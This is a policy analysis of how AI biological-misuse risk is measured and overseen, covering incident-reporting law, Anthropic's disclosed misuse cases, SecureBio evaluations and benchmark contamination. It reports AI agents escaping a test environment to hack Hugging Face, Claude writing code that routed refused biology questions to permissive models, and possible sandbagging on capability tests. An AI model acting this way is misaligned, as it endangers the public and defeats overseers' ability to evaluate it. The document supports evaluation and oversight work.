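Harm is harder to detect when the drug causes a common illness. Suppose 5,000 of the million users would have had a heart attack that year anyway, and the drug causes another 100. Chance alone could easily move the total by 100, and no individual doctor would find a heart attack in an older patient unusual.

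Researchers can help expose a wrong verdict by using insurance claims and hospital records to compare people taking the drug with similar people taking another treatment. They count every recorded heart attack, whether or not a doctor blamed the drug, and they know how many people took it. But doctors may have given the new drug to sicker patients, and that difference could create or hide a rise in heart attacks as small as 2%.

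All these methods depend on having plenty of cases to count.

### Ten years without an attack

AI-assisted biological attacks are too rare to count in this way. A regulator gets a separate observation from each of a million patients, while a year without an attack is closer to a single observation.

Suppose the yearly chance of such an attack is either 1% or 2%, and ten years pass without one. The probability of a quiet decade is about 90.4% (0.99^10) at the lower risk and about 81.7% (0.98^10) at the higher one, so the quiet decade favours the lower figure by only about 1.11 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 53% confident in the lower one. It would take roughly 227 quiet years to favour it by 10 to 1, even though the higher figure means twice as many expected attacks.

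Quiet years do count against very high estimates. If the yearly chance were 20%, a quiet decade would happen only about 11% of the time, so it would favour the 1% figure over the 20% figure by more than 8 to 1. The rule of three is too rough for only ten years, but the exact calculation behind it gives an upper limit of about 26% a year. These figures assume that the risk stayed constant, which is unlikely while models keep improving.

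The relevant number is how many people have seriously tried to make a weapon with the model, and nobody knows it. A developer might point to the millions of people who have used its model without incident, but almost none of them were trying to make a weapon.

Analysts therefore have to estimate the risk indirectly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI, sets out a way to estimate risk from the results of capability tests, using historical case studies, expert judgment and comparisons with similar kinds of event. The method makes the assumptions easier to dispute, but a few more years without an attack will hardly show whether they were right.

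Even a real attack might not expose a wrong verdict. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) pointed out that a deliberate release of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. If investigators did identify an attacker who had used a downloaded model, there might be no company record of the conversation.

Even a complete record would not show what the attacker could have done without AI. Suppose a certain kind of attacker succeeds 1% of the time alone and 2% of the time with AI, and that AI never causes anyone to fail. If such an attacker succeeds with AI, there is a 50% chance that they would have succeeded without it.

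An averted attack usually leaves no public trace. A person who gives up after a model refuses to help has little reason to tell anyone, and police who stop a plot may not release the details. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a safeguard that stopped ten attackers from one that no attacker tried to get past.

### California's definition of an incident

One possible substitute is an incident reporting system. Carpenter and Ezell noted that a US government advisory committee on AI had called for one in 2023, with the FDA's adverse event system as a reference point. California's SB 53 now requires such reporting, but for biological misuse the requirement generally applies only after people have been hurt.

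The California Legislature defined four kinds of "critical safety incident". The one that best fits a biological attack is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The law's threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An attack that injured 20 people would therefore appear not to count, unless it fell under another kind, such as an injury resulting from stolen model weights. The only kind that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer. If a user obtained a working weapon protocol but was arrested before using it, the law would not normally require a report.

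A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The shorter deadline doesn't cover mere attempts, because it also applies only to critical safety incidents.

After an attack, officials could use this system to learn of the developer's part in it and compare what happened with the developer's published risk assessment. Members of the public can also report incidents, so officials needn't depend entirely on the developer to notice them. But a report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

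Officials can't learn from the system how often people try to misuse a model or how close they get. The developer may also have to decide whether the model materially contributed to the harm, which can be a hard question, before it knows whether the definition requires a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) similarly argues that officials often need a report to find out whether an incident shows greater danger, so the law should not make that finding a condition of reporting. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

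Arnold and Llerena were writing about a cyberattack that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. The company's AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The public learned about it because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it.

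The gap is now well known. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has called for SB 53 to be strengthened, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans in September. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It says California would still need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

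From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated findings each year. If those findings include no biological incidents, they will show only that developers reported no attack that met the definition, which readers would probably have known already.

### Anthropic's five cases

The most detailed public evidence about attempted biological misuse came from a company's voluntary disclosure. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. It said it knew of no private company that had previously published such evidence from its own platform.

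| Research | Claude's part | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Later edited some of the research outputs | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
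| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block the request |
| An atlas of venom toxins and a system for optimising them | Helped develop both | Largely did not intervene |
| Redesigning toxins by computer for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports | Largely did not intervene |

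Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, explaining that it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm and that identifying them could endanger them. This reason for secrecy is closer to patient privacy than to a trade secret or an information hazard. Anthropic also said it was withholding the specific biological agents and techniques, although it named chikungunya and described the other work in general terms. It did not publish the conversations.

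Some of the details were embarrassing to Anthropic, which had little commercial reason to invent them. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform involved in the chikungunya case, the operator regained access within days. The operator then built a system to send other companies' more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code, because the operator had described the task as fixing unnecessary refusals.

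Anthropic's judgments about uplift are harder to assess. It concluded that the five cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats uplifted by Claude. In the bird flu case, it estimated that Claude had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that a stronger model would have helped much more. This estimate may well be right, but a reader would need the conversations to check it.

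*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz's article in the New York Times, reports that two outside specialists read Anthropic's account before it came out. They were Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, and Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The article mentions no review of the underlying conversations. Weber called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", but Anthropic did not go that far. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon.

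In the chikungunya case, Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities and the affected AI companies. Those companies could presumably search their records for matching requests, but the public could not. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported growing calls for government review of new models to replace voluntary consultations between developers and federal officials.

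### Do misuse reports work like adverse event reports?

A misuse report can expose a weak safeguard before anyone knows the user's intentions, just as an adverse event report can alert the FDA to a problem before anyone has proved that the drug caused it. Anthropic said its biological safety classifier let most of the toxin work through by design, because it was meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The cases showed that working scientists with state support were seeking a different kind of help.

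The comparison is weaker for measuring risk. The FDA can compare adverse event reports with prescription figures to estimate roughly how common a problem is. Anthropic supplied only part of such a denominator. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but it did not say how many had notable potential for harm. Readers also cannot divide the five cases by 35, because Anthropic chose the cases as illustrations and did not say that they came from that search.

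A count of detected cases also depends on how well the company can monitor its users. The chikungunya platform used a service that did not retain its users' conversations, which hid their content from Anthropic. If more users chose such services, or moved to a rival's model, Anthropic would detect fewer cases while the danger stayed the same. Better monitoring could raise the count and make a safer year look worse.

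The largest difference from drug regulation may be who controls the data. A drug company can't stop a doctor or patient from reporting an illness directly to the FDA, and researchers can study hospital records that the company doesn't own. When a user talks privately with a model, often only the developer can notice a problem. Anthropic decided which cases to investigate and which to publish, and SB 53 would not have required it to report any of them as a critical safety incident unless serious harm had followed.

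### How much can near misses show?

Even if attacks are rare, AI developers can still observe attempts at misuse. They can see what a suspicious user asked and which requests their safeguards blocked. These records come from people pursuing real projects, whereas volunteers in uplift trials have to imitate an attacker's work. Aviation regulators similarly study near misses because crashes happen too seldom to teach them enough.

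Counting attempts could provide much stronger evidence than counting attacks. Suppose a developer thinks its model attracts either 10 or 20 serious attempts a year, and it observes 10. If attempts occur independently, that one year favours the lower figure by about 21 to 1, compared with 1.11 to 1 from a decade without attacks. But this assumes that the developer detects every attempt. It would also count 10 if there were 20 and it caught half of them.

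Attempts can also provide some evidence of uplift. If a model drafts a grant application in an hour, a specialist can estimate how long the scientist would have needed without it. A developer could compare users' progress before and after changing a safeguard. But most of the important work happens in a laboratory the developer can't see. In the bird flu case, Anthropic had to infer from the labels on the researcher's data that the group probably had physical samples of the virus.

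A developer also can't responsibly let a dangerous project continue just to see whether it succeeds. Once it bans the user, it can no longer observe the work, even though the outcome would be most informative then. Aviation investigators have studied enough crashes to know which kinds of near miss are most likely to lead to one. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks, so 20 blocked attempts could be evidence of a serious threat or could have come from 20 people who would have failed anyway.

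The users a developer catches may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic observed that people who openly state a malicious purpose are often unsophisticated, while more capable ones disguise their work as ordinary science. Some dangerous users therefore look harmless, and the resemblance also casts suspicion on some harmless scientists.

Near misses are better at overturning a reassuring verdict than at confirming one. If a developer had cleared a model assuming that only novices would seek dangerous help from it, one well-documented case involving professional virologists would be enough to reopen the decision. Arnold and Llerena proposed requiring reports of unexpected events, including those that reveal advanced biological capabilities or failed safeguards, before anyone is harmed. Such a rule would alert officials to more of these cases, but a year without reports would still be weak evidence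 that the model was safe.

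## What changes when tests and models change within months?

AI-assisted attacks are too rare to reveal whether a verdict on a model was wrong, so confidence in the verdict has to come mostly from the test behind it. Drug regulators also rely on tests whose full results the public can't read, but outsiders know roughly how those tests work, and the methods will probably still be considered sound years later. An AI developer can alter a model within days, and the test used to examine it may be out of date within a year or two.

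### What stays fixed in a drug trial

A drug trial tests a molecule that won't change. If the company later alters the active ingredient, it has a new drug and needs new evidence. Before the trial starts, the company also commits to a protocol that states who may take part, what dose they receive, which outcome matters most and how statisticians will analyse the results. The company can amend the protocol, but if it swaps the main outcome after seeing the data, a reviewer can compare the two versions and ask why.

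Much of a drug trial's method follows guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards. Its E6 guideline, adopted in 1996, covers how to run a trial, including consent, record-keeping and checks on the data. E9, adopted in 1998, covers the statistics, such as how to randomise patients and what to do about those who drop out. A statistician who knows E9 can make a fair guess at the main analysis in a confidential file. The FDA also has time to ask questions, since it usually aims to decide on a new compound within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months for a priority drug.

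Drug-testing methods change substantially, but the changes come years apart. The ICH adopted a third version of E6 in January 2025, and the FDA published it that September. The new version leaves more room for newer trial designs and technology. In April 2025 the FDA also announced a plan to phase out required animal tests for some drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies, and to rely more on computer models and lab-grown human tissue. A statistician can still make sense of a trial that a company ran under the 1996 version of E6.

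A drug can stop working because the disease changes. In January 2022 the FDA restricted two antibody treatments for Covid-19 because they no longer worked against the Omicron variant, although the trial reports were still accurate about the earlier virus. Flu vaccine manufacturers replace the virus strains in most years, and the FDA accepts the update without a new trial that counts infections because the manufacturing process stays the same and doctors have decades of experience with earlier versions. This is probably the closest medical parallel to an updated AI model, but a model update can change behaviour that nobody meant to alter.

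### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

An AI evaluator may have only a few weeks to assess a model before its release. SecureBio had 22 days between its first access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and the model's release on November 17. OpenAI supplied updated launch-candidate configurations on November 6, a week after SecureBio's preliminary findings and a week before its final report.

The initial variant scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. The expert baseline was 21.6%. The new model also did slightly better than Astra on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a test of very specialised knowledge. Another test required it to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. Its scores ranged from 77.9% to 106.6%, and it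 beat the published results on some tasks.

SecureBio's most consequential finding was that one early variant, tested with the biological safety classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous task. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100%. Every version with the full production safeguards also refused 100% throughout the assessment, because the classifiers blocked the requests. SecureBio still considered the model's own refusals important, since an attacker might get around the classifiers and a developer might switch them off for trusted users.

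The second figure is good news, though perhaps a little less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI knew what kind of request had caused the problem and SecureBio measured the correction with the same benchmark. New requests of a different kind would have better tested how far the correction extended.

From the preliminary findings alone, a reader would think that the model almost never refused this task without outside help, and from the final result alone, they wouldn't know there had been a problem. The assessment therefore needs to include dates and variants as well as scores. Including the dates and variants doesn't give an attacker much help.

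### From a new test to a revised one

SecureBio launched the VCT in April 2025. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions about problems in virology laboratories, many with an image. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. It also gave virologists questions matched to their specialities, which made the human baseline fairly generous.

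Those virologists averaged 22.1%, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outscored the median expert, was released in February 2024, more than a year before the test's launch.

| Model | Date | VCT score | Comparison with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75th percentile |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early 2025 | 37.6% | 81st percentile |
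| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | Beat 94% of them |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | April 2026 | 52.0% | Beat all of them |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-release | Autumn 2026 | About 61% | About 39 points above the baseline |

Developers quickly came to depend on the VCT. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The VCT was among the three most common benchmarks, so a fault in it could have affected several companies' safety cases at once.

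By November 2026, SecureBio had a revised version of the VCT, called VCT-v2, which makes it harder for a model to find answers through shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. If the model had depended heavily on shortcuts in the original, it should have done worse on the revision, so this is some evidence that the older scores were sound. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the revision may also have made some questions easier.

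### Why a score goes out of date

A benchmark is saturated for a particular use when leading models score too well for it to distinguish them. Scores on the VCT can still rise above 61%, but the number of experts a model beats no longer separates the leading models. According to SecureBio, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat every expert who had taken the test, and GPT-5.5 was the second. A company that used human performance as its danger threshold would therefore need a different threshold or a harder test.

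Even a model that answered every question correctly might score below 100%, because some of the official answers may be wrong. Early on, SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and it began to consider how to measure progress once expert knowledge was no longer a reliable standard. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, a perfect virologist would score 95%, and a model that scored 98% would probably have learned to imitate the mistakes. Drug trials sometimes record deaths wrongly too, but death doesn't become a less reliable measure as drugs improve.

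Testers respond by replacing tests. In April 2026 SecureBio used two benchmarks, ABC-Bench and ABLE, to assess GPT-5.5's ability to carry out long tasks. Seven months later, its summary for GPT-6.2 Astra reported two different ones. OpenAI's November card added several exploratory tests, including EUREKA-Bench, in which, Turner reported, a model has to invent new methods for computational biology. That month OpenAI also introduced 100 routine laboratory tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. New tests are often better, but each replacement makes it harder to compare a new model with an old one. SecureBio tries to limit this problem by running different models under identical configurations and publishing the results on a dashboard that covers more than three years. It also intends the dashboard to show when a test has saturated.

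Better elicitation can change a verdict even if the test and the model stay the same. SecureBio observed that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting code with the wrong indentation. A user could write a small program to correct that. Suppose a developer sets its danger threshold at 50% and its model scores 45% because of such errors. If someone else fixes them six months later and the same model scores 60%, the original score honestly reported what the testers had achieved, but the conclusion that the model was below the threshold was wrong. By contrast, an unchanged pill doesn't become stronger as patients gain practice in taking it, although people do find new ways to tamper with opioid tablets.

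Refusals can hide a capability too. GPT-5.5 refused so often on most of the ABLE tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions about human pathogens but scored very well on those it answered. SecureBio therefore often reports refusal-corrected scores, which leave refusals out of the calculation. These scores can mislead if the questions the model answered were unusually easy.

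Some models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on OpenAI's tests for the "High" level of biological capability, one step below Critical, and Mowshowitz worried about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The scores contain no direct evidence of sandbagging. But if researchers later find a way to prevent it, they may have to reconsider low scores in earlier files.

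### Which GPT-6.2 Astra?

A single model name can cover several products. SecureBio's variants of GPT-6.2 Astra shared one checkpoint, a saved state of the trained model, but had different safeguards. On the VCT, four variants scored between about 59% and 62%. On the hazardous task, the refusal rate ranged from zero for an unreleased "railfree" variant, which lacked biological safeguards, to 100% for the production versions. Someone who knew only the model's name could therefore predict its virology score fairly well, but not whether it would refuse.

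The checkpoint can also change during an assessment. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The main results came from the one it had been told best represented the launch version, and from a railfree version of that checkpoint. Without SecureBio's list of the configurations it used, an outsider couldn't tell whether a published result applies to the model on sale.

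A developer may update a product without renaming it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety card for an October update to two models that kept their names. OpenAI was right to publish it, because a customer who read only the original card would have been reading about an earlier version.

### Refusals before and after release

The clearest evidence of changes after release comes from SecureBio's benchmark, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from an ordinary user and answer the other 144. The second group includes harmless questions about sensitive subjects, so a model can't do well on both parts by refusing everything.

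The team ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. If a safety filter blocked the request, the software recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models usually decided by majority vote whether the answer contained what the user had asked for. A substantive answer that began with a warning didn't count as a refusal.

On July 2, 2026, Marshall and colleagues reran their May test on four leading models, using the same prompts and grading.

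| Model | Hazardous prompts refused in May | Hazardous prompts refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 46% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

The three large changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because the team used the same prompts and averaged ten runs. Almost all of Gemini's refusals in July came from a filter that had produced none in May, so Google had apparently added or tightened a safeguard around the model. The four models' rates of answering harmless questions changed by no more than about two points.

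SecureBio now runs these tests regularly. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the biggest change was in Claude Opus 5.5, which answered 37.3% of the 144 benign prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, an increase of about 28 prompts. It still refused nearly 99% of the hazardous ones. The change was consistent with Anthropic's statement that it had been reducing false alarms from its safety classifiers. Over roughly the same month, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. Most of the other models stayed steady.

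Opus 5.5 became more useful to biologists without becoming noticeably more willing to help with dangerous requests, so an old file would make it look worse than it was. An old file on Grok 4.7 would make its safeguards look better than they were. A reader needs a new test, because safeguards don't always improve or always weaken as a file ages.

BioTIER is a limited measure of danger. A response counts as an answer whether or not it is accurate or useful, and the standard test uses one direct question at a time without trying to trick the model. BioTIER is good for detecting that a developer has changed something, but finding out whether the change would help an attacker requires more work.

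The test will probably change too, because SecureBio plans to add prompts in other languages and cover new risks. It was therefore sensible for Reflection AI to specify the March 16, 2026 release of BioTIER when it reported results for its Beam model. Even if the prompts stay the same, the results depend on the three AI graders. Repeating the test in ten years would require those graders, or evidence that their replacements made the same judgments.

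### Secrecy that protects the test

AI evaluators also keep test questions private to prevent contamination, in which published answers enter a later model's training data. This reason for secrecy has no close counterpart in drug trials.

In a test of biological knowledge, contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which could cause a false alarm. In a test of refusals, a leak can make a model look safer, because a developer could train it to refuse the published prompts while it still answers slightly different ones. Marshall and colleagues noted that researchers have also used WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about hazardous biology, as a target for unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. If the method only suppresses those answers, the model will do badly on the test but may retain knowledge of the subject.

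Evaluators can reduce accidental contamination by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, in their files. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. An evaluator can also prompt a model with the beginning of the string. If the model supplies the rest, it was almost certainly trained on files containing the string. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, included a canary string, but OpenAI still found that parts of BIG-bench had entered GPT-4's training data, and left the benchmark out of the results it published in 2023.

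A canary string works only if developers look for it and people who copy the questions also copy the string. A screenshot or paraphrase in an online discussion can easily omit it. If a model can't complete the string, that is weak evidence that it hasn't seen the questions, because it might have learned them from a page without the string.

A holdout set, such as the questions SecureBio keeps private and compares with the rest, gives stronger protection if the private and shared questions are similarly difficult. Suppose a model scores 70% on 200 shared questions and 55% on 100 private ones. The gap of 15 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 3 to 27, so it is reasonable to suspect contamination. With only 30 private questions, the interval would run from about minus 4 to 34, and the same gap could be due to chance. A holdout set therefore has to be fairly large, which is expensive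 when specialists write every question.

OpenAI's test with 21 unpublished laboratory results avoids contamination in a similar way, since no website could have contained the answers. But the academics who supplied the results will presumably want to publish them. Once they do, the questions will no longer be reliable for testing models trained later.

Even private questions have to reach the model, and if the evaluator uses the developer's computers, the developer might keep a record of them. Protecting a test also conflicts with making it useful. SecureBio offers BioTIER to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers through a gated request process, according to its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Developers need the prompts to find weaknesses before release, but they can also train on them, so the evaluator should withhold some of them.

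Drug trials keep some information secret to protect the result. In a blinded trial, patients and doctors don't know who received the placebo, because knowing might affect what they report. The company can reveal the assignments once the trial ends and nobody can alter the data. Professional exams are closer to AI tests, because examiners reuse questions and future candidates would like to see them.

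This reason for secrecy applies to the questions and answers, and only until the evaluator stops using the test. It can't justify hiding the score, the number of questions or the date. Before a retired question is published, someone should check separately whether it is still hazardous. The evaluator should also check whether the new version reuses old material. Publishing the original VCT could spoil VCT-v2 if the two share questions, and would end a useful record of how models' scores have changed on one fixed test.

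BioTIER shows how little an evaluator may need to hide. For each of the four models with the highest refusal rates, the same theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the model wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Marshall and colleagues published these figures but called the theme "CA-1" to avoid revealing its subject. Readers can see how serious the weakness is, and developers with access to the benchmark can work on it. Once developers have fixed it, the theme's name may be safe to publish, unless older models that people can still download have the same weakness.

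### Opening the file ten years later

Delayed disclosure can still help patients because doctors may prescribe a drug for decades. A 2001 paper on Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial using the company's documents and individual patient records. They found that paroxetine had worked no better than a placebo and had caused more harm. The correction was shamefully late, but doctors were still prescribing the drug.

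An equally accurate correction to an AI file would usually be worth much less after that long.

| Part of the file | Drug after ten years | AI model after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Usually the same molecule, perhaps as a cheaper generic | Often retired, or changed under the same name |
| Test | Still familiar to statisticians | Possibly saturated, revised or abandoned |
| Raw records | Patient outcomes that researchers can reanalyse | Transcripts that people can read, though rerunning the test needs the model and its safeguards |
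| Remaining danger | Usually little | Some prompts or laboratory details may still help an attacker |

Suppose people use a model for 18 months. If outsiders find an error in its safety assessment after three months, the developer can still protect users and the public for the remaining 15, but after ten years it is too late to change how anyone uses that model. For example, learning in 2035 that o3 should have scored 48% on the VCT instead of 44% would mainly correct the historical record.

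A retired model's file may stay dangerous for longer than it stays scientifically useful. SecureBio estimated in its BioTIER launch post that the best models with public weights were about four months behind the best closed ones. The least cautious model in its study usually answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. Prompts from the file could therefore still work on other models, and a ten-year delay could remove most of the benefit of publishing it while leaving much of the risk.

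Shorter delays make more sense when tests and models change within months. On December 2, SecureBio published the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, 33 days after delivering its preliminary findings and 15 days after the model's release. Readers could still use the information then. Scores and configurations can usually be published when the model is released.

Models with public weights are an exception. Anyone who keeps a copy can run the same file in ten years, so in one sense it is as stable as a molecule. People may still be using it then, so an old assessment could remain valuable for a long time. But users can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and the assessment would then describe only the version they started with.

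### Can old files show whether evaluators were careful?

However, even after a model is no longer in use, its file may still show whether the evaluators made sensible judgments. A later reader could see whether they ignored alarming transcripts or lowered their standards just before a release. Staff who expect outsiders to read their work may also be more careful.

Even if the model is no longer running, an old file would be particularly useful for checking the order of events. Developers sometimes drop a test because they think it is faulty, and they are often right. Dated messages could show whether staff noticed the fault before or after a model reached the danger threshold. They could also show how many variants the evaluators tested, and whether the developer published only the most reassuring result.

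But the reply supports early disclosure much more strongly than late disclosure. Suppose an evaluator issues 12 verdicts a year and makes a serious error in one in five. If each file opens after a year, the evaluator will have made two or three serious errors before outsiders see the first file. If files open after ten years, it will have made about 24. By then the people responsible may have changed jobs and the evaluator may use completely different methods.

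An outsider who reads the file can also judge the evaluators' reasoning more easily than whether their conclusion was right. The evaluators may have reached a correct conclusion from a poor test, or guessed correctly for bad reasons. Without patient outcomes to compare the conclusion against, the best check is to rerun the old model with better methods.

Rerunning a test exactly requires someone to keep the model, along with its safety classifiers, the testing software, the questions and the AI graders. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. California makes developers keep unredacted documents, but these aren't working copies of the systems they describe. FDA rules offer a useful precedent. They require reserve samples from certain drug studies to be kept, usually for at least five years, so that someone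 can check what the researchers tested. An AI regulator could require an archived model for the same reason, but the archive would have to be well guarded because a stolen version without safeguards would be dangerous.

If researchers rerun a 2026 evaluation in 2036 and use new tools to get 80% from a model that originally scored 45%, the original verdict may have been wrong even though the evaluators did good work. It is fairer to compare their work with what a competent team could have done at the time. Drug reviewers can consult the version of E9 in force during a trial. AI evaluators have fewer settled standards, although the 2025 STREAM checklist gives later readers at least one dated account of what experts thought a good report should contain.

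## Who sees the full evidence, and what can they do with it?

Drug reviewers read the evidence before a drug goes on sale, and they can demand a missing study or refuse the drug. Those two powers make their secrecy easier to accept. As of December 2026, no reviewer has both powers over AI-biology findings before a model's release. The European Union comes closest, because it can demand the evidence and order a developer to withdraw a model. American and British government testers mostly see what developers agree to show them.

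### The main reviewers

| Reviewer | Access | Power to demand data | Power to block release | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for comparison | The company's dossier | Yes | Yes, because no drug goes on sale without approval | Summaries at approval |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models and safeguards, by agreement | None | None of its own | None |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Models and safeguards, by agreement | None | None | None |
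| EU AI Office | Documents and, if those fall short, the model itself | Yes, since August 2, 2026 | No advance approval, but it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No general duty to publish test evidence |
| California | Published documents, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Only the reports the law requires, unless the state sues | None | Developers publish frameworks and summaries; the state publishes yearly incident findings from 2027 |
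| New York, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Only the reports the law requires | None | Developers publish their frameworks |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Similar to New York, with independent audits from 2028 | Through the audits | None | Developers publish their frameworks |
| Private evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to | None | None | Only under their own policies or contracts |

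CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not make the testing transparent to the public or cover every leading developer.

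In *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and staff to work beside the government's testers. This could well help with biology. But Anthropic can withdraw the promise, and it presumably decides which models qualify. A drug company that wants to sell in the United States can't decide whether regulators see its evidence or which of its drugs they review.

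### Europe's powers

The EU's AI Act gives its AI Office powers that escalate in three steps (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under Article 91, the office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are inadequate, or if the office's Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model and request access to its source code. Under Article 93, it can require safeguards or, in the most extreme case, order the developer to withdraw or recall the model.

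These powers cover biology, since the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. The AI Office could therefore ask for the marking scheme that Ho and Berg could not find for Anthropic's planning trial. The 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel could help it judge the answer. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

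The main difference from drug approval is that an AI model goes on sale even if no regulator has reviewed it, whereas an unreviewed drug stays off the market. A later recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

The AI Office also seems likely to use its powers sparingly. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with developers as the "first tool of choice" and formal powers as a fallback when dialogue falls short. Staffing is another limit. Christoph cites a report in which the research group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

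Most large developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, according to Christoph. Meta is still bound by the Act and can expect more requests for information.

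### State laws and company promises

California doesn't collect developers' unredacted assessments, so it mostly enforces what they have said in public. Under SB 53, it can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but the usefulness of those fines depends on what the framework promises.

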